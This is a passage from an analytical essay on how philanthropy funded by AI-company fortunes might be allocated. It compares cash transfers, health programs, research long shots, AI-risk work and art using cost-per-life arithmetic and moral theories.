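The yearly costs are much smaller. Treating severely malnourished children would cost $450 million a year, small payments that encourage parents to finish their children's vaccinations up to $600 million, and reading help for each new group of pupils $600 million. A donor who funded the whole list would spend about $20 billion once and then struggle to spend as much in later years, unless more of the money went to cash transfers.

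### How evaluators compare charities with cash

GiveWell, the charity evaluator, compares programs by how much good they do per dollar relative to a cash benchmark. It measures good in units, each equal to doubling one person's consumption for a year at the $2.15-a-day poverty line. GiveWell (2026) puts the benchmark at about 0.003 units per dollar, so one unit costs roughly $300. A program rated at six times the benchmark produces a unit for about $50. GiveWell also assigns values to better health and longer life, so it can rate health programs on the same scale.

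The benchmark used to be the main program of GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to people in extreme poverty. GiveWell's *GiveDirectly’s Cash for Poverty Relief Program* starts with a $1 million donation, 85 percent of which reaches recipients. At $1,100 per household, the donation helps about 3,300 people who were living on $533 a year at local prices. Their consumption rises by 76 percent in the first year, and the gains over the next nine years add up to 134 percent of the first year's gain. These gains alone make the program 1.7 times as good as the old benchmark. Other effects, especially the extra income of neighbors who received nothing, raise the estimate to between three and four times the old benchmark.

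GiveWell sets its cost-effectiveness threshold at the level where it expects to fund everything above it. This year it lowered the threshold from 8 to 6, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), so it will now fund programs that cost more for the same benefit. It expects its grants to grow from $418 million in 2025 to around $1 billion. Saving a life costs least in places with a lot of malaria and few bed nets, or with many unvaccinated babies. For example, cash incentives for vaccination in northern Nigeria cost about $4,500 per life saved. As donors fully fund these programs, the remaining ones cost more per life saved, and Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, estimates that the cost will rise from about $5,000 to about $15,000. At the higher price, the $3.9 billion that an Anthropic co-founder could give beyond the 80 percent pledge would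 save 260,000 children instead of 780,000.

That is still many children. There is also a limit to how far the value of a donation can fall. If GiveWell's threshold fell to three or four, ordinary cash transfers would qualify, and hundreds of millions of people could receive them.

Coefficient Giving uses a different unit, the value of giving one dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. In July it lowered its bar for global health and wellbeing from about 2,000 to about 1,000 (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). It will now pay up to $100 for a year of healthy life, double its previous limit. It thinks its new bar equals about 4.5 on GiveWell's scale.

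These conversions are much less reliable than they look. When the two organizations rated the same sample of Coefficient Giving's grants in 2025, their estimates differed by a factor of about three, according to Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025). They agreed closely on GiveWell's grants, which have stronger evidence behind them. So the disagreement over research and policy grants is larger than the change in the bar. Estimates also depend on the measure used. The Happier Lives Institute (2024), which rates charities by their effect on wellbeing, finds GiveDirectly several times less cost-effective than other charities it has evaluated.

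### How much charities could absorb

Nick Allardice, GiveDirectly's chief executive, warns in *The Absorption Problem* that most charities couldn't spend far more money quickly and well. Even counting hospitals and universities, only a few dozen nonprofits spend more than $1 billion a year, and the largest aid charities spend $2 billion to $3 billion. The table combines Allardice's figures with estimates from CGD posts, including *How to Spend Your AI Philanthropy on Education*.

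| Organization or program | Now | Could absorb |
|---|---|---|
| GiveDirectly | About $100 million abroad in 2024 | $1.4 billion within a few years |
| Gavi, malaria vaccination | 25 African countries | $4 billion to $5 billion by 2030 |
| International Rescue Committee, severe malnutrition | 600,000 children a year | $450 million a year for 10 million children, within five years |
| Bed nets against malaria | $100 million to $150 million a year through the Against Malaria Foundation | Hundreds of millions a year |
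| 34 education groups | About $650 million a year | Perhaps as much again |

Together these total about $4 billion a year, if Gavi's money is spread over four years. The optimistic assumption in another CGD post is that a third of the new giving will go to global development, which is $12 billion a year at Ransohoff's lower figure. The organizations in the table could use about a third of that.

Gavi, which helps poor countries buy vaccines, could probably use money soonest, because it has already cut its plans for lack of funds. It wanted $11.9 billion for 2026 to 2030 and now forecasts $9.3 billion (Gavi, *Financial update including forecast*, 2026). Only about $6 billion of its funding was new pledges (Donor Tracker, *Beyond the headline*, 2026). After the United States withdrew $1.58 billion, Gavi lowered its goal for malaria vaccine coverage from 85 to 70 percent (The News, *Children's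 lives at risk from US funding cuts to vaccine alliance*).

GiveDirectly's history shows why growth takes time. In 2020 it increased its deliveries from $40 million a year to about $250 million, and Allardice writes that this nearly broke the organization. Starting work in a new country takes one to two years. In Uganda, rumors spread that GiveDirectly was buying votes, and nobody in the government knew the charity well enough to defend it. Officials shut the program down, and recovering took two years. GiveDirectly thinks it could at most double its spending in a single year. Even its $1.4 billion would be less than 0.3 percent of what continuous cash for everyone would cost.

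Allardice also doubts that programs keep their effect as they grow. In a Kenyan trial of hiring teachers on contract, test scores rose by 0.18 standard deviations in schools where a charity ran the program, but did not measurably rise where the government ran it. Fast growth carries a similar risk, because a founder who checked every detail during the trial can't do so with thousands of staff.

Small local groups might be able to use more money than large donors assume. *A Tsunami of AI Philanthropy Money Is Coming. Are You Ready?* (Vota, 2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation caps grants in its community program at 10 percent of a group's budget, and that nearly 3,000 organizations applied in the first round. A health charity in Kenya could handle a grant of that size as easily as one in Ohio, but the program accepts only American groups. Only about 13 percent of international grant money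 from US foundations goes to organizations registered in the country where they work.

The World Bank is the largest channel. Donors can set up trust funds there for particular programs, which governments deliver. These funds paid out $26.6 billion in 2025, 42 percent more than the year before, and CGD thinks a lack of donations limits them more often than the Bank's capacity does. If AI donors want to spend tens of billions a year on poverty, they will probably have to send much of it through governments, whatever the Kenyan result suggests.

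### Funding health systems instead of programs

CGD's *New AI Philanthropy Should Fund Country Health Partnerships, Not Just Interventions* proposes that donors choose committed governments and support their health budgets, instead of choosing diseases. Money earmarked for one disease can't move when a better use appears. In a simple comparison, a clinic that offers the four best treatments across all diseases gains 117 years of healthy life per $1,000, while a clinic limited to the four best HIV treatments gains 52. Mothers and newborns need working referrals, safe blood and emergency care all at once, which no single-disease program provides. When a donor leaves, services that depend on its money may collapse, as happened when the United States closed its aid agency.

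Governments in low-income countries spend about $17 per person a year on health, or $12 billion in total, while an essential package of health services would cost $79 per person. Closing that gap would take around $44 billion a year, more than Ransohoff's lower figure for all AI giving.

The proposal itself is much smaller, at $2.55 billion a year. Of this, $50 million would help some 30 countries set up institutions that decide which treatments to pay for first. The other $2.5 billion would go into the health budgets of six to ten poor countries, at around $200 per year of healthy life gained. Donors would add no more than half of what each government already spends on health. To absorb $2.5 billion, the chosen countries would therefore need to spend at least $5 billion of the $12 billion that all low-income governments spend on health, so the list could not consist mainly of small countries.

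The plan also costs $200 per year of healthy life, twice what Coefficient Giving will now pay. The post concedes that bed nets do more per dollar but argues that health systems keep working after donors leave. That is plausible, but the $200 figure is based on current spending and doesn't measure the lasting benefit. The estimated return on the $50 million assumes that half the countries succeed and that those countries match India, where advice on which treatments to buy returned $9 for every dollar spent. The post discloses that its author has long managed the network that such a program would copy.

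### Spending now or later

Suppose a donor has $1 million and saving a life costs $5,000. Giving now saves 200 people. If the donor instead invests the money at 7 percent a year for ten years, it grows to $1.97 million. That would save 393 people at today's cost, but only 131 if the cost has risen to $15,000. Waiting saves more lives only if the cost stays below about $9,800. To make up for a tripling of the cost, the investment would have to earn nearly 12 percent a year.

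AI shares might earn that much, but they could also collapse. An even chance of $2 billion or nothing is worth $1 billion on average, but it does less good than a certain $1 billion. If the first billion saves lives at $5,000 each and the second at $15,000, the gamble saves about 133,000 people on average, while the certain billion saves 200,000. So a donor whose wealth is nearly all in one company has good reason to sell some shares early and spend the proceeds.

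The need is also unusually great now. More than four million children under five die each year in low-income and lower-middle-income countries, and most of these deaths are preventable. In 2025 the United States cut its foreign aid by roughly $40 billion a year, about as much as Ransohoff's lower estimate of the new giving.

People who expect AI to make the world far richer have another reason to give quickly. In a July discussion with Berger, published in Asterisk as *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich argued that donors who expect abundance in ten or twenty years should spend much faster, because fewer causes will need their money later. Coefficient Giving gives a similar reason but calls it secondary. The argument depends on abundance reaching the poorest people. If the gains stayed with the owners of AI companies, people on $2 a day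 would still need help, and a donor who had kept shares in those companies would have far more to give them.

The best reasons to delay spending are that donors could learn more about which programs work and charities could build the capacity to use more money. GiveWell's estimate of the value of cash transfers has more than tripled, so a donor who relied on the old estimate would have undervalued them. But evaluators learn mostly by studying programs that somebody has funded, and charities need money to hire and train staff. Both points favor increasing spending steadily over starting late.

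Coefficient Giving is following roughly that plan. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. This year Moskovitz and Tuna raised their commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, and they expect later AI donors to take over. In September, Coefficient Giving offered up to $50 million or more each to new funds that could eventually absorb at least $100 million from other donors (Coefficient Giving, *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving*, 2026). It was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, according to Smith's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026).

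Coefficient Giving admits that the later money may not come. The amount depends on the value of the shares, the fraction that donors soon give away, and the fraction of those gifts that goes to global health and wellbeing. If each were half of what Coefficient Giving expects, the total would be one eighth of the expected amount. Charities that had expanded would then have to shrink. But the first billion would still have saved lives at a fairly low cost, so spending it seems worthwhile even if less money follows than expected.

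### Payout rates and donor-advised funds

How much of this matters depends on how fast the owners give. Allardice estimates that the very rich usually give about 1.2 percent of their assets a year, and Reich estimates 1 to 1.5 percent. The table applies several annual giving rates to the $470 billion.

| Yearly payout | Where the rate comes from | Sum per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | Usual giving by the very rich | $5.6 billion |
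| 5% | Legal minimum for US private foundations | $23.5 billion |
| 10% | Ransohoff's lower estimate | $47 billion |
| 20% | Reported average for donor-advised funds | $94 billion |

If AI donors gave at the rate rich people normally do, a third of the money would be less than $2 billion, and the charities in the earlier table could use all of it. The charities' capacity would become a serious obstacle only if the donors gave several times faster.

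Reich calls donor-advised funds "a scandal" because the law doesn't require them to pay out anything each year, and the company that runs the account earns fees on money that stays invested. Wealth advisers are already recommending these accounts to Anthropic's staff. Berger is less worried, since the accounts pay out around 20 percent a year on average and hold about $300 billion, half of what Americans give in a year. Berger thinks it matters more that donors of shares avoid tax on the gain, and that the deduction is worth most to people in the highest tax bracket.

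Reich replied that sponsors don't publish payouts for each account. An average of 20 percent could mean that every donor gives 20 percent each year, or that half give 40 percent and the other half nothing. Berger's average is good evidence that the accounts as a whole don't trap money, but many young employees could still leave theirs untouched for years. Reich suggests that anyone who needs such an account for tax reasons should commit to paying out 10 or 20 percent of it a year.

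## Should large projects be funded while basic needs are unmet?

The OpenAI Foundation has promised $25 billion for curing diseases and AI resilience. At $5,000 per life saved, the same money would save five million people, or about 1.7 million at the $15,000 that Berger expects it to cost later. The foundation's choice is easy to defend if its projects can be expected to do as much good. Otherwise, defending it requires an argument that doesn't depend on counting lives.

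### The projects

In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (2026), board chair Bret Taylor names three starting points in medicine. The foundation will pay research institutions to study how Alzheimer's disease develops, find measurable signs of it and check whether existing drugs could treat it. It will also fund open health data and look for underfunded diseases that kill many people. Sam Altman called cures "perhaps the most important way to increase quality of life long-term", according to Business Today's *OpenAI names leaders for its nonprofit arm, pledges $1 billion*.

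The data program has made its first grants, worth more than $125 million. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, explain that AI has begun to produce new results in mathematics, where anyone can check a proof without new observations, but that many breakthroughs in medicine will need more data. One grantee, OpenADMET, will publish data on how the body absorbs and distributes drugs and then hold prediction contests. Another, CTD Commons, will try to buy the regulatory files of failed drug programs so later teams can learn from them.

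The foundation's AI resilience program includes independent testing of AI models and research on keeping children safe when they use AI. Other donors favor new scientific institutes. Ransohoff puts the annual budget of the Arc Institute, a biomedical research center in California, at about $150 million. That money could save 30,000 lives a year at $5,000 each. In the Asterisk discussion, Reich urged anyone with a few billion dollars to start a university. The moderator, Clara Collier, replied that student numbers are falling and that small experimental colleges already struggle to fill their places.

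A May column in the Indian newspaper DT Next argues that AI donors should build museums, cathedrals, public gardens and even mansions for themselves. It says donors of Bill Gates's generation funded good health programs but left no great buildings, while earlier donors paid for Carnegie Hall and much of the Metropolitan Museum of Art.

### How many lives a long shot has to save

The usual argument for funding risky projects is based on expected value, the sum of an option's possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) compared two $1 million grants. One would certainly prevent 500 early deaths. The other had a 90 percent chance of achieving nothing and a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000. Open Philanthropy counted them as equally good because both prevent 500 deaths on average.

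The same reasoning shows how large a success must be to justify a long shot. If a donor has a budget $B$, proven charities save a life for $c$ dollars and the project succeeds with probability $p$, a success must save

$$N=\frac{B}{c\,p}$$

lives to break even. One billion dollars at $5,000 a life saves 200,000 people. A project with a 1 percent chance of success must therefore save 20 million. At $15,000 a life, the proven charities save about 67,000 people and the project must save about 6.7 million.

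The table takes a project that would save 20 million lives if it worked and changes only the probability.

| Chance of success | Lives saved on average | Compared with charities at $5,000 a life | Compared with charities at $15,000 a life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,000,000 | 10 times as many | 30 times as many |
| 1% | 200,000 | Equal | 3 times as many |
| 0.33% | 67,000 | A third | Equal |
| 0.1% | 20,000 | A tenth | Three tenths |

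Few people can tell a 1 percent chance from a 0.1 percent chance by thinking about it, yet the project would match the charities at the first and do only a tenth as much good at the second. A donor who likes the project can easily settle on the higher figure. Between 2002 and 2012, companies tested 244 compounds against Alzheimer's in clinical trials, and American regulators approved one, which eases symptoms without stopping the disease. Even 1 percent would therefore have been optimistic for any single compound, although better data and AI may have improved the odds since.

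The probability must also reflect what the gift changes. If other funders would pay for the same research next year, the donor's billion brings the cure forward by only one year.

Most of the people that malaria programs save are small children, who gain perhaps 60 years each, while a cure for Alzheimer's might give a patient six healthy years. A donor who counts years instead of lives therefore needs the cure to help 200 million patients to match saving 20 million children. Around 6.5 million people develop the disease each year. With a 1 percent chance of success, the project would have to bring the cure forward by about 30 years, assuming it reached every patient, or by 10 years if saving a life from malaria costs $15,000. With a 10 percent chance, three years would be enough at the lower cost per life.

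For AI risk, more lives are at stake and the probabilities are less certain. With 8.2 billion people alive, a billion dollars would save 200,000 lives on average, as many as the malaria programs, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by one in 41,000. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, the median answer for the chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome was 5 to 10 percent, depending on the wording. The survey did not cover how far a grant could lower that chance. If a billion dollars removed a thousandth of a 5 percent risk, it would save 410,000 lives on average, about twice as many as the malaria programs. If it removed a ten-thousandth, it would save 41,000, about a fifth as many. No evidence favors one of these fractions over the other.

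Counting people not yet born makes the required effect even smaller. The table assumes that births continue at the current rate of about 130 million a year.

| People counted | Cut in extinction risk needed to match 200,000 lives |
|---|---|
| Everyone alive today | 1 in 41,000 |
| Also those born in the next 1,000 years | 1 in 690,000 |
| Also those born in the next million years | 1 in 650 million |

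With the last assumption, almost any grant with some connection to AI safety looks better than almost any health program. *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, by the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, shows that this problem has no comfortable solution. A donor who always chooses the larger expected value must accept terrible odds for a big enough prize, while one who refuses must sometimes pass up an enormous gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. The only alternative is to rank one option above a second and the second above a third, without ranking the first above the third. A donor can reasonably decline a one-in-650-million chance, but can't justify the refusal with a theory that avoids all these problems.

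### What large research programs have returned

Open Philanthropy looked for cases in which a donor took a big risk and succeeded. The Rockefeller Foundation funded farm research that led to the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yield crops in poor countries. Wikipedia credits the Green Revolution with saving over a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick was, by one historian's account, the only funder of the crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. One success on that scale would make up for a very large number of failures.

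Open Philanthropy admits that such examples may suffer from survivorship bias, since people remember the donors who succeeded. It replies that few philanthropists worked on that scale to begin with. This partly addresses the concern, but knowing what the average grant returned would still require counting the failures.

Studies of whole research programs avoid this problem because they include the failures. A 2008 study for the Wellcome Trust and other British funders estimated that each pound of public and charitable money spent on heart research returned the equivalent of 9 pence a year forever in better health, and about 30 pence a year in wider economic gains. The health benefits took around 17 years to arrive. Discounted at 3.5 percent a year, the 9 pence is worth about £2.60 today, and the combined 39 pence about £11. That is a good return for Britain. But a dollar does about fifty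 times as much good for someone on $1,000 a year as for someone on $50,000, so an average research grant for British patients did less good than giving the money to very poor people. This comparison somewhat understates the value of the research, because the estimate leaves out patients in poor countries who later took the same drugs.

Research aimed at poor people's problems has done much better. Alston, Pardey and Rao estimated in 2020 that CGIAR, the network of crop research centers that grew out of the Green Revolution, had returned about ten dollars for every dollar spent over half a century, mostly to farmers and consumers in developing countries. Crop research probably returned more per dollar than cash transfers on average, even counting the gains to recipients' neighbors, though many of its beneficiaries were richer than the people GiveDirectly pays.

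The results suggest that the conflict between funding research and meeting basic needs is partly about which research to fund. Developing a malaria vaccine, for example, is a large, uncertain project that could also meet a basic need.

### Public goods, later generations and taste

A public good is something that many people can use at once and that is hard to charge for, so businesses supply too little of it. Scientific data are a standard example. Mahajan and Trefethen argue that some valuable datasets may never exist because no single institution has enough reason to pay for them. About 90 percent of drug candidates fail in clinical trials, and the files on the failures usually stay confidential, so another company can repeat the same mistake.

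This doesn't always take much money. CTD Commons received $500,000, according to Entrevue's *OpenAI finance la constitution de bases de données médicales*, and its organizer expects to pay only tens of thousands of dollars for each set of files. The grant would have to save 100 lives on average to match the malaria programs, or 33 at the higher cost per life. It would reach 100 if it had a 1 percent chance of speeding up a drug enough to save 10,000 people. That seems plausible for a well-chosen set of files, though two of the group's attempts to buy files this year failed.

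Berger argues that neither governments nor markets will put much effort into a malaria vaccine, because the people who need one can't vote in American elections and have too little money to interest drug companies. The same reasoning favors work on catastrophic AI risk, since most of the people a catastrophe would harm are foreigners, children or not yet born. It gives little reason to fund Alzheimer's research, because rich countries have millions of older voters who fear the disease, and a company that cured it would earn a fortune.

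Research can help later generations because a useful discovery stays useful after the grant runs out, whereas the poverty programs need new money every year. But the children they save also grow up, work and have families, and later generations will probably be richer than people in extreme poverty today. In Asterisk, Reich accepted that donors can look further ahead than politicians or companies do, but said that much of the reasoning about events 300 years from now "is guesswork".

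Ransohoff makes a different case and expects the new donors to care about what makes a life good, a question that the data-driven giving of the Gates era was not designed to answer. In the passage quoted in Semafor's *How will the tech barons be remembered?*, these donors would rely on "squishier instruments like taste". A related complaint in the Stanford Social Innovation Review is that one idea of doing good, maximizing measurable impact, has crowded out others. Measurement does favor projects with quick, countable results over works like the Sistine Chapel.

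The argument is weaker as a guide to spending this year. If AI makes people much richer, later donors will easily afford beautiful buildings, but nobody will be able to help the children who died in the meantime. That is a reason to save lives first and build museums later. It doesn't apply to things that could be lost for good, such as a language with few remaining speakers or a cathedral on fire.

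Amy Schiller believes that in an ideal world the state should meet basic needs, leaving donors to fund what makes life more than bare existence, according to the notes to the podcast episode *Amy Schiller reimagining the role of philanthropy*. The notes also raise the question of whether donors must first help to bring that world about. After the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame in Paris, donors gave about €850 million to rebuild it, enough to save roughly 190,000 lives at $5,000 each. Schiller's division of labor would excuse these donors if governments were already saving those people, but governments were not.

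### People with urgent claims

Many people feel that a child who is ill now has a stronger claim than someone whom a future drug might save. This can't be because the child is a known individual, since nobody can tell afterwards which children were saved by donated bed nets. Most of the children who sleep under the nets would never have caught severe malaria.

Suppose a hospital can either treat one woman who will otherwise die or vaccinate a million people who each have a one in 10,000 chance of dying from a disease. Vaccination saves 100 people. If the hospital compares claims one at a time and discounts each by the person's chance of dying, the woman's claim is 10,000 times as strong as anyone else's, so the hospital would treat her and let 100 people die. Very few people would defend that, and the same rule would count against bed nets. Bed nets differ from a long shot because someone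 is practically certain to benefit from them, while the long shot has a 99 percent chance of helping nobody.

Scanlon's and Voorhoeve's objection to adding up small benefits does not depend on risk. In *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014), Voorhoeve argues that weaker claims can be added up against a stronger one only if each person may put their own claim ahead of a stranger's stronger one. Enough people's legs can outweigh one life, since a person may save their own leg instead of a stranger's life, but no number of headaches can, since nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache.

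By this test, a cure for Alzheimer's could come before saving children's lives if it helped enough patients, because losing one's memory and independence is serious enough to weigh against a child's death. Art projects could not come first on the grounds that they make an afternoon in a museum more enjoyable, since that benefit is too small to weigh against a death.

Singer reaches a similar conclusion about art while still adding up benefits across people. In *Good Charity, Bad Charity* (2013), he imagines a $50 million museum wing that a million people a year will enjoy for 50 years, so each improved visit costs a dollar. A donor who gives $100,000 pays for 100,000 of them. Singer supposes that the same sum would save 1,000 people from 15 years of blindness. He then imagines a demon who blinds one in every hundred visitors for 15 years, and says that anyone who visited the wing would be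 crazy.

His example also works for saving lives. At $5,000 a life, the $50 million would save 10,000 people, so building the wing means valuing 5,000 improved visits as highly as one life. Few people would take a one in 5,000 chance of dying to see a new gallery. At $15,000 a life, the chance would be one in 15,000, which would probably still put off most visitors.

Defenders of art can object that Singer treats its value as a collection of benefits too small to notice. Growing up near a great library or concert hall may change a person's whole life, and that change could pass Voorhoeve's test. This is the best reply, but it is a much stronger argument for building a library in a town that has none than for adding a wing to a famous museum.

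Voorhoeve's rule is also awkward for governments. If small pleasures never outweigh a death, a city should not spend anything on parks while the same money could save a stranger's life abroad. Most people will think a city may favor its own residents to some extent, but a foundation with a mission to benefit all of humanity can less easily justify favoring one group.

### Projects that suit the giver

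A company that makes AI will tend to notice problems that AI can solve. The OpenAI Foundation describes its task as putting AI to work in new ways, and nearly all the recent work on its website involves AI. The foundation also has money at stake, since a 1 percent rise in the value of its OpenAI holdings is worth about $1.7 billion, more than the $1 billion it hopes to invest in a year. A grant that persuades hospitals to rely on AI could therefore enrich the foundation even if it did little for patients.

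Some of the spending counts against this suspicion. According to Entrevue, the foundation's largest gift as of September was $100 million to the Common Health Coalition, which helps people get existing treatments for hepatitis C. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) says that the 163 American nonprofits sharing the foundation's latest $50 million may use any AI tool or none. But the foundation chose them for exploring how AI can help their communities.

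Funding AI safety raises the same worry, though less obviously. Work on catastrophic risk flatters developers by implying that they are building the most important technology in history, and donations may cover precautions that companies should have to pay for themselves. But outsiders with no shares in AI companies also worry about these risks, and the case for reducing them isn't weaker because some of its supporters are rich.

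In *Effective Altruism's big payday*, the philosopher Kathleen Stock (2026) makes this charge against individual donors, arguing that people who judge actions by their total benefits can easily convince themselves that what suits them is for the general good. One example is the advice to build mansions for the sake of future tourists. One safeguard is to ask whether a donor would still fund the project if it used a rival's technology and carried someone else's name.

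### Hits-based giving and the barbell

Open Philanthropy calls its approach to risky grants "hits-based giving". It expects a few huge successes to make up for many failures, as in venture capital, so it doesn't require strong evidence, a high chance of success or the agreement of experts. Its essay on the approach argues that any rule that would have blocked the Green Revolution is a bad rule for this kind of giving. Donors can take such risks more easily than companies because they don't have to make a profit.

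This approach makes failure hard to recognize. Berger says that perhaps 1 percent of the bets will produce the value of the whole portfolio. A donor who makes 100 grants with a 1 percent chance each still has a 37 percent chance of no success at all. After 100 failures, which would cost $1 billion at $10 million a grant, the donor can't tell bad luck from bad judgment. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposed a study of how often such grants succeed. Foundations could help by recording the odds before each grant and publishing the results.

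Berger combines the two approaches in what he calls a barbell. Coefficient Giving is one of the largest funders of GiveWell's proven charities and also makes risky grants, many of them for research that would help poor people. He values the proven programs partly because a donor can find out when they are failing.

The barbell, which splits money between proven charities and long shots, makes sense if returns fall as a donor spends more on one thing. Suppose a donor has $2 billion. The first billion spent on proven charities saves 200,000 people, and the second saves only 67,000. The first billion spent on a long shot gives it a 1 percent chance of saving 20 million people, and the second raises that chance only to 1.2 percent. Splitting the money saves an expected 400,000 people, compared with 267,000 if it all goes to proven charities and 240,000 if it all goes to the long shot.

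| Use of the $2 billion | Lives saved on average |
|---|---|
| Everything to proven charities | 267,000 |
| Everything to the long shot | 240,000 |
| One billion to each | 400,000 |

Splitting the money is much better in this example, but the result still depends on an invented probability. If the first billion gave the long shot only a 0.2 percent chance of success, it would save 40,000 people on average, and the donor should spend everything on proven charities. Splitting is better only if that chance is above a third of one percent.

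### Splitting a budget between moral views

Some disagreements about large projects are about values, and no study would settle them. In *Worldview Diversification*, Karnofsky (2016) defines a worldview as a set of debatable beliefs that favors one kind of giving, and he recommends putting significant money behind every worldview a donor finds highly plausible. Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy at the time and joined Anthropic in 2025, according to the *Holden Karnofsky* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, so his argument may well influence how the company's staff give.

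He illustrates a clash of values with chickens. By the estimates he used, $100 buys one extra year of human life through bed nets, or 10,000 hen-years of better life through campaigns against cages. Someone who values a hen's year as much as a person's should rate the campaigns 10,000 times better than bed nets, and someone who thinks hens don't matter should rate them worthless. A donor who gave the first view a 1 percent chance of being right would still rate the campaigns 100 times better. The answer again depends almost entirely on the value given to a hen's year, which nobody can check.

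Karnofsky's main argument for splitting a budget across worldviews relies on diminishing returns. He guesses that, in causes such as AI risk, ten times as much money does only about twice as much good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a tenth of the budget does 5 units of good when spent on the best one and 1 unit when spent on any other. Spending everything on the best one does 2 × 5 = 10 units of good, while splitting the money evenly does 5 + 9 = 14. If the best worldview were more than nine times as good as the others, spending everything on it would do more good. So the argument works when worldviews are roughly comparable, as Karnofsky says, but it doesn't apply to the chickens, where the gap is in the thousands.

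He also imagines people with different values making a deal before they know which of them will be rich. They might agree that whoever gets rich will spend some of the money on the others' causes. Under the same guess about returns, a rich person who put only a tenth of the money into a favorite cause would still achieve half as much there as by spending all of it, and everyone else would gain a great deal. This is probably the most attractive argument for a donor enriched by AI to share money among causes, because it treats the fortune as something that could easily have gone to someone else.

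Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, a later statement with the same title, names four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, catastrophic risks, scientific and technological progress, and concern for animals. It argues that these cannot be measured on a common scale and says that Coefficient Giving generally divides money according to how credible it finds each one. It accepts that this approach will not do the most good by any single standard.

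Splitting money into fixed budgets can also achieve less for every cause than another allocation would, as Sempere (2023) points out in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*. Suppose a fund gives health and AI safety equal budgets each year. In the first year, $10 million saves 2,000 lives or buys 10 units of safety. In the second, it saves 1,000 lives or buys 30 units. Moving $10 million from safety to health in the first year and back in the second gains 1,000 lives and 20 units of safety. The budgets' managers could agree to this trade, but only if they can estimate what each cause will achieve, and avoiding such comparisons was part of the appeal of splitting.

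The right split also depends on how the donor handles uncertainty. *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification*, another forum post, shows that a donor who maximizes expected value should put everything into one cause, while one who wants to make the worst case as good as possible should split the money equally. A third rule, minimizing the average squared error, divides the money in proportion to the donor's beliefs. Under these rules, someone who is 60 percent sure that health programs are the better of two causes would give them 100, 50 or 60 percent of the money, respectively. None of the rules accounts for diminishing returns, which are probably a better reason for a donor with billions to split the money.

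### Enough money for every value

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn suggested another way to resolve this conflict. If advanced AI creates vast wealth, a tiny fraction of it could almost fully satisfy many different values, including basic welfare for everyone, the protection of nature, and various cultural and charitable causes. People who disagree about what matters most could then agree to fund all of these.

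A company with profits equal to 10 percent of world output would owe about $2.2 trillion a year under the brackets in The Windfall Clause. Giving cash to everyone in extreme poverty would take $500 billion of that, and closing the gap in poor countries' health services another $44 billion. That would leave more than $1.6 trillion a year for science, safety and art, nearly three times what Americans now give to all charities.

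Today's donors are nowhere near that. If they spend $47 billion a year, every billion for an institute or a museum is a billion less for people in extreme poverty. The argument is a good reason to get developers to commit to sharing a future windfall while committing still costs them little, but it doesn't help decide how to divide this year's money. Some values also can't be satisfied with a small share of the wealth, since a utilitarian who wants as much happiness as possible would always have a use for the last trillion dollars.

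### What sufficientarians and prioritarians would fund

Sufficientarians who give absolute priority to people below the threshold would fund art only once everyone has reached it, unless funding art sooner leaves the poor no worse off. Their view of medical research depends on whom it helps. By Crisp's standard of eighty good years, a child who dies of malaria at two falls 78 years short, while a person who develops Alzheimer's at 78 falls two years short.

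Crisp's threshold also makes AI risk a more urgent cause than it may seem. Half the people alive today are under about 31, so human extinction would leave most of them decades short of the threshold. A sufficientarian can therefore support AI safety work for the sake of people already alive, without counting anyone unborn. That work would still have to be compared with bed nets, and the comparison depends on the same unknown fractions of risk.

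Prioritarians never rule a project out, but their weighting can make one much harder to justify. Suppose a year of life counts as one unit of wellbeing for everyone. A child saved at two who lives to 62 gains 60 units, and a patient cured at 78 who lives to 84 gains six. The ratio is 10 to 1 unweighted and about 19 to 1 with the square-root weighting. With the weighting, the Alzheimer's project would need to cure around 390 million patients instead of 200 million, which means bringing the cure forward by about 60 years. A malaria vaccine project benefits fully from the weighting, since most of the people it would save are small children in poor countries. If it cost $1 billion and had a 10 percent chance of success, it would need to save two million of them when it succeeded to break even.

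## Who has the first claim: the poorest, fellow citizens or people harmed by AI?

A malaria vaccine paid for with AI money would mostly save children in Africa. An American might object that the money came from American companies, and a translator whose customers now use a chatbot might object that some of it came from translators. A person can have a claim to the money because they are in need, because they belong to the same society as the owners, or because AI has harmed them.

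### Dividing $100 billion

A farmer in Malawi who lives on $2 a day can appeal to need. A nurse in Ohio who earns $80,000 a year can appeal to living in the same country as the AI companies, and a German translator whose income fell from $60,000 to $25,000 because of AI can appeal to harm. Some people have two grounds. An Ohio family whose electricity bill rose because of data centers is both American and harmed, and a Kenyan who labels violent text for an AI company's contractor may be both poor and harmed.

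| Who shares the $100 billion | Number of people | Each receives |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive | 8.2 billion | $12 |
| People in extreme poverty | 847 million | $118 |
| US residents | 340 million | $294 |
| Workers who lost their jobs to AI, if there are a million | 1 million | $100,000 |

The farmer's $2 a day at local prices is only about $260 a year in actual dollars, which is about $130 below the extreme poverty line. Receiving $118 would nearly close that gap for one year, while an equal share of $12 would equal about 17 days of the farmer's income. For an American on $50,000, $294 is about two days' income.

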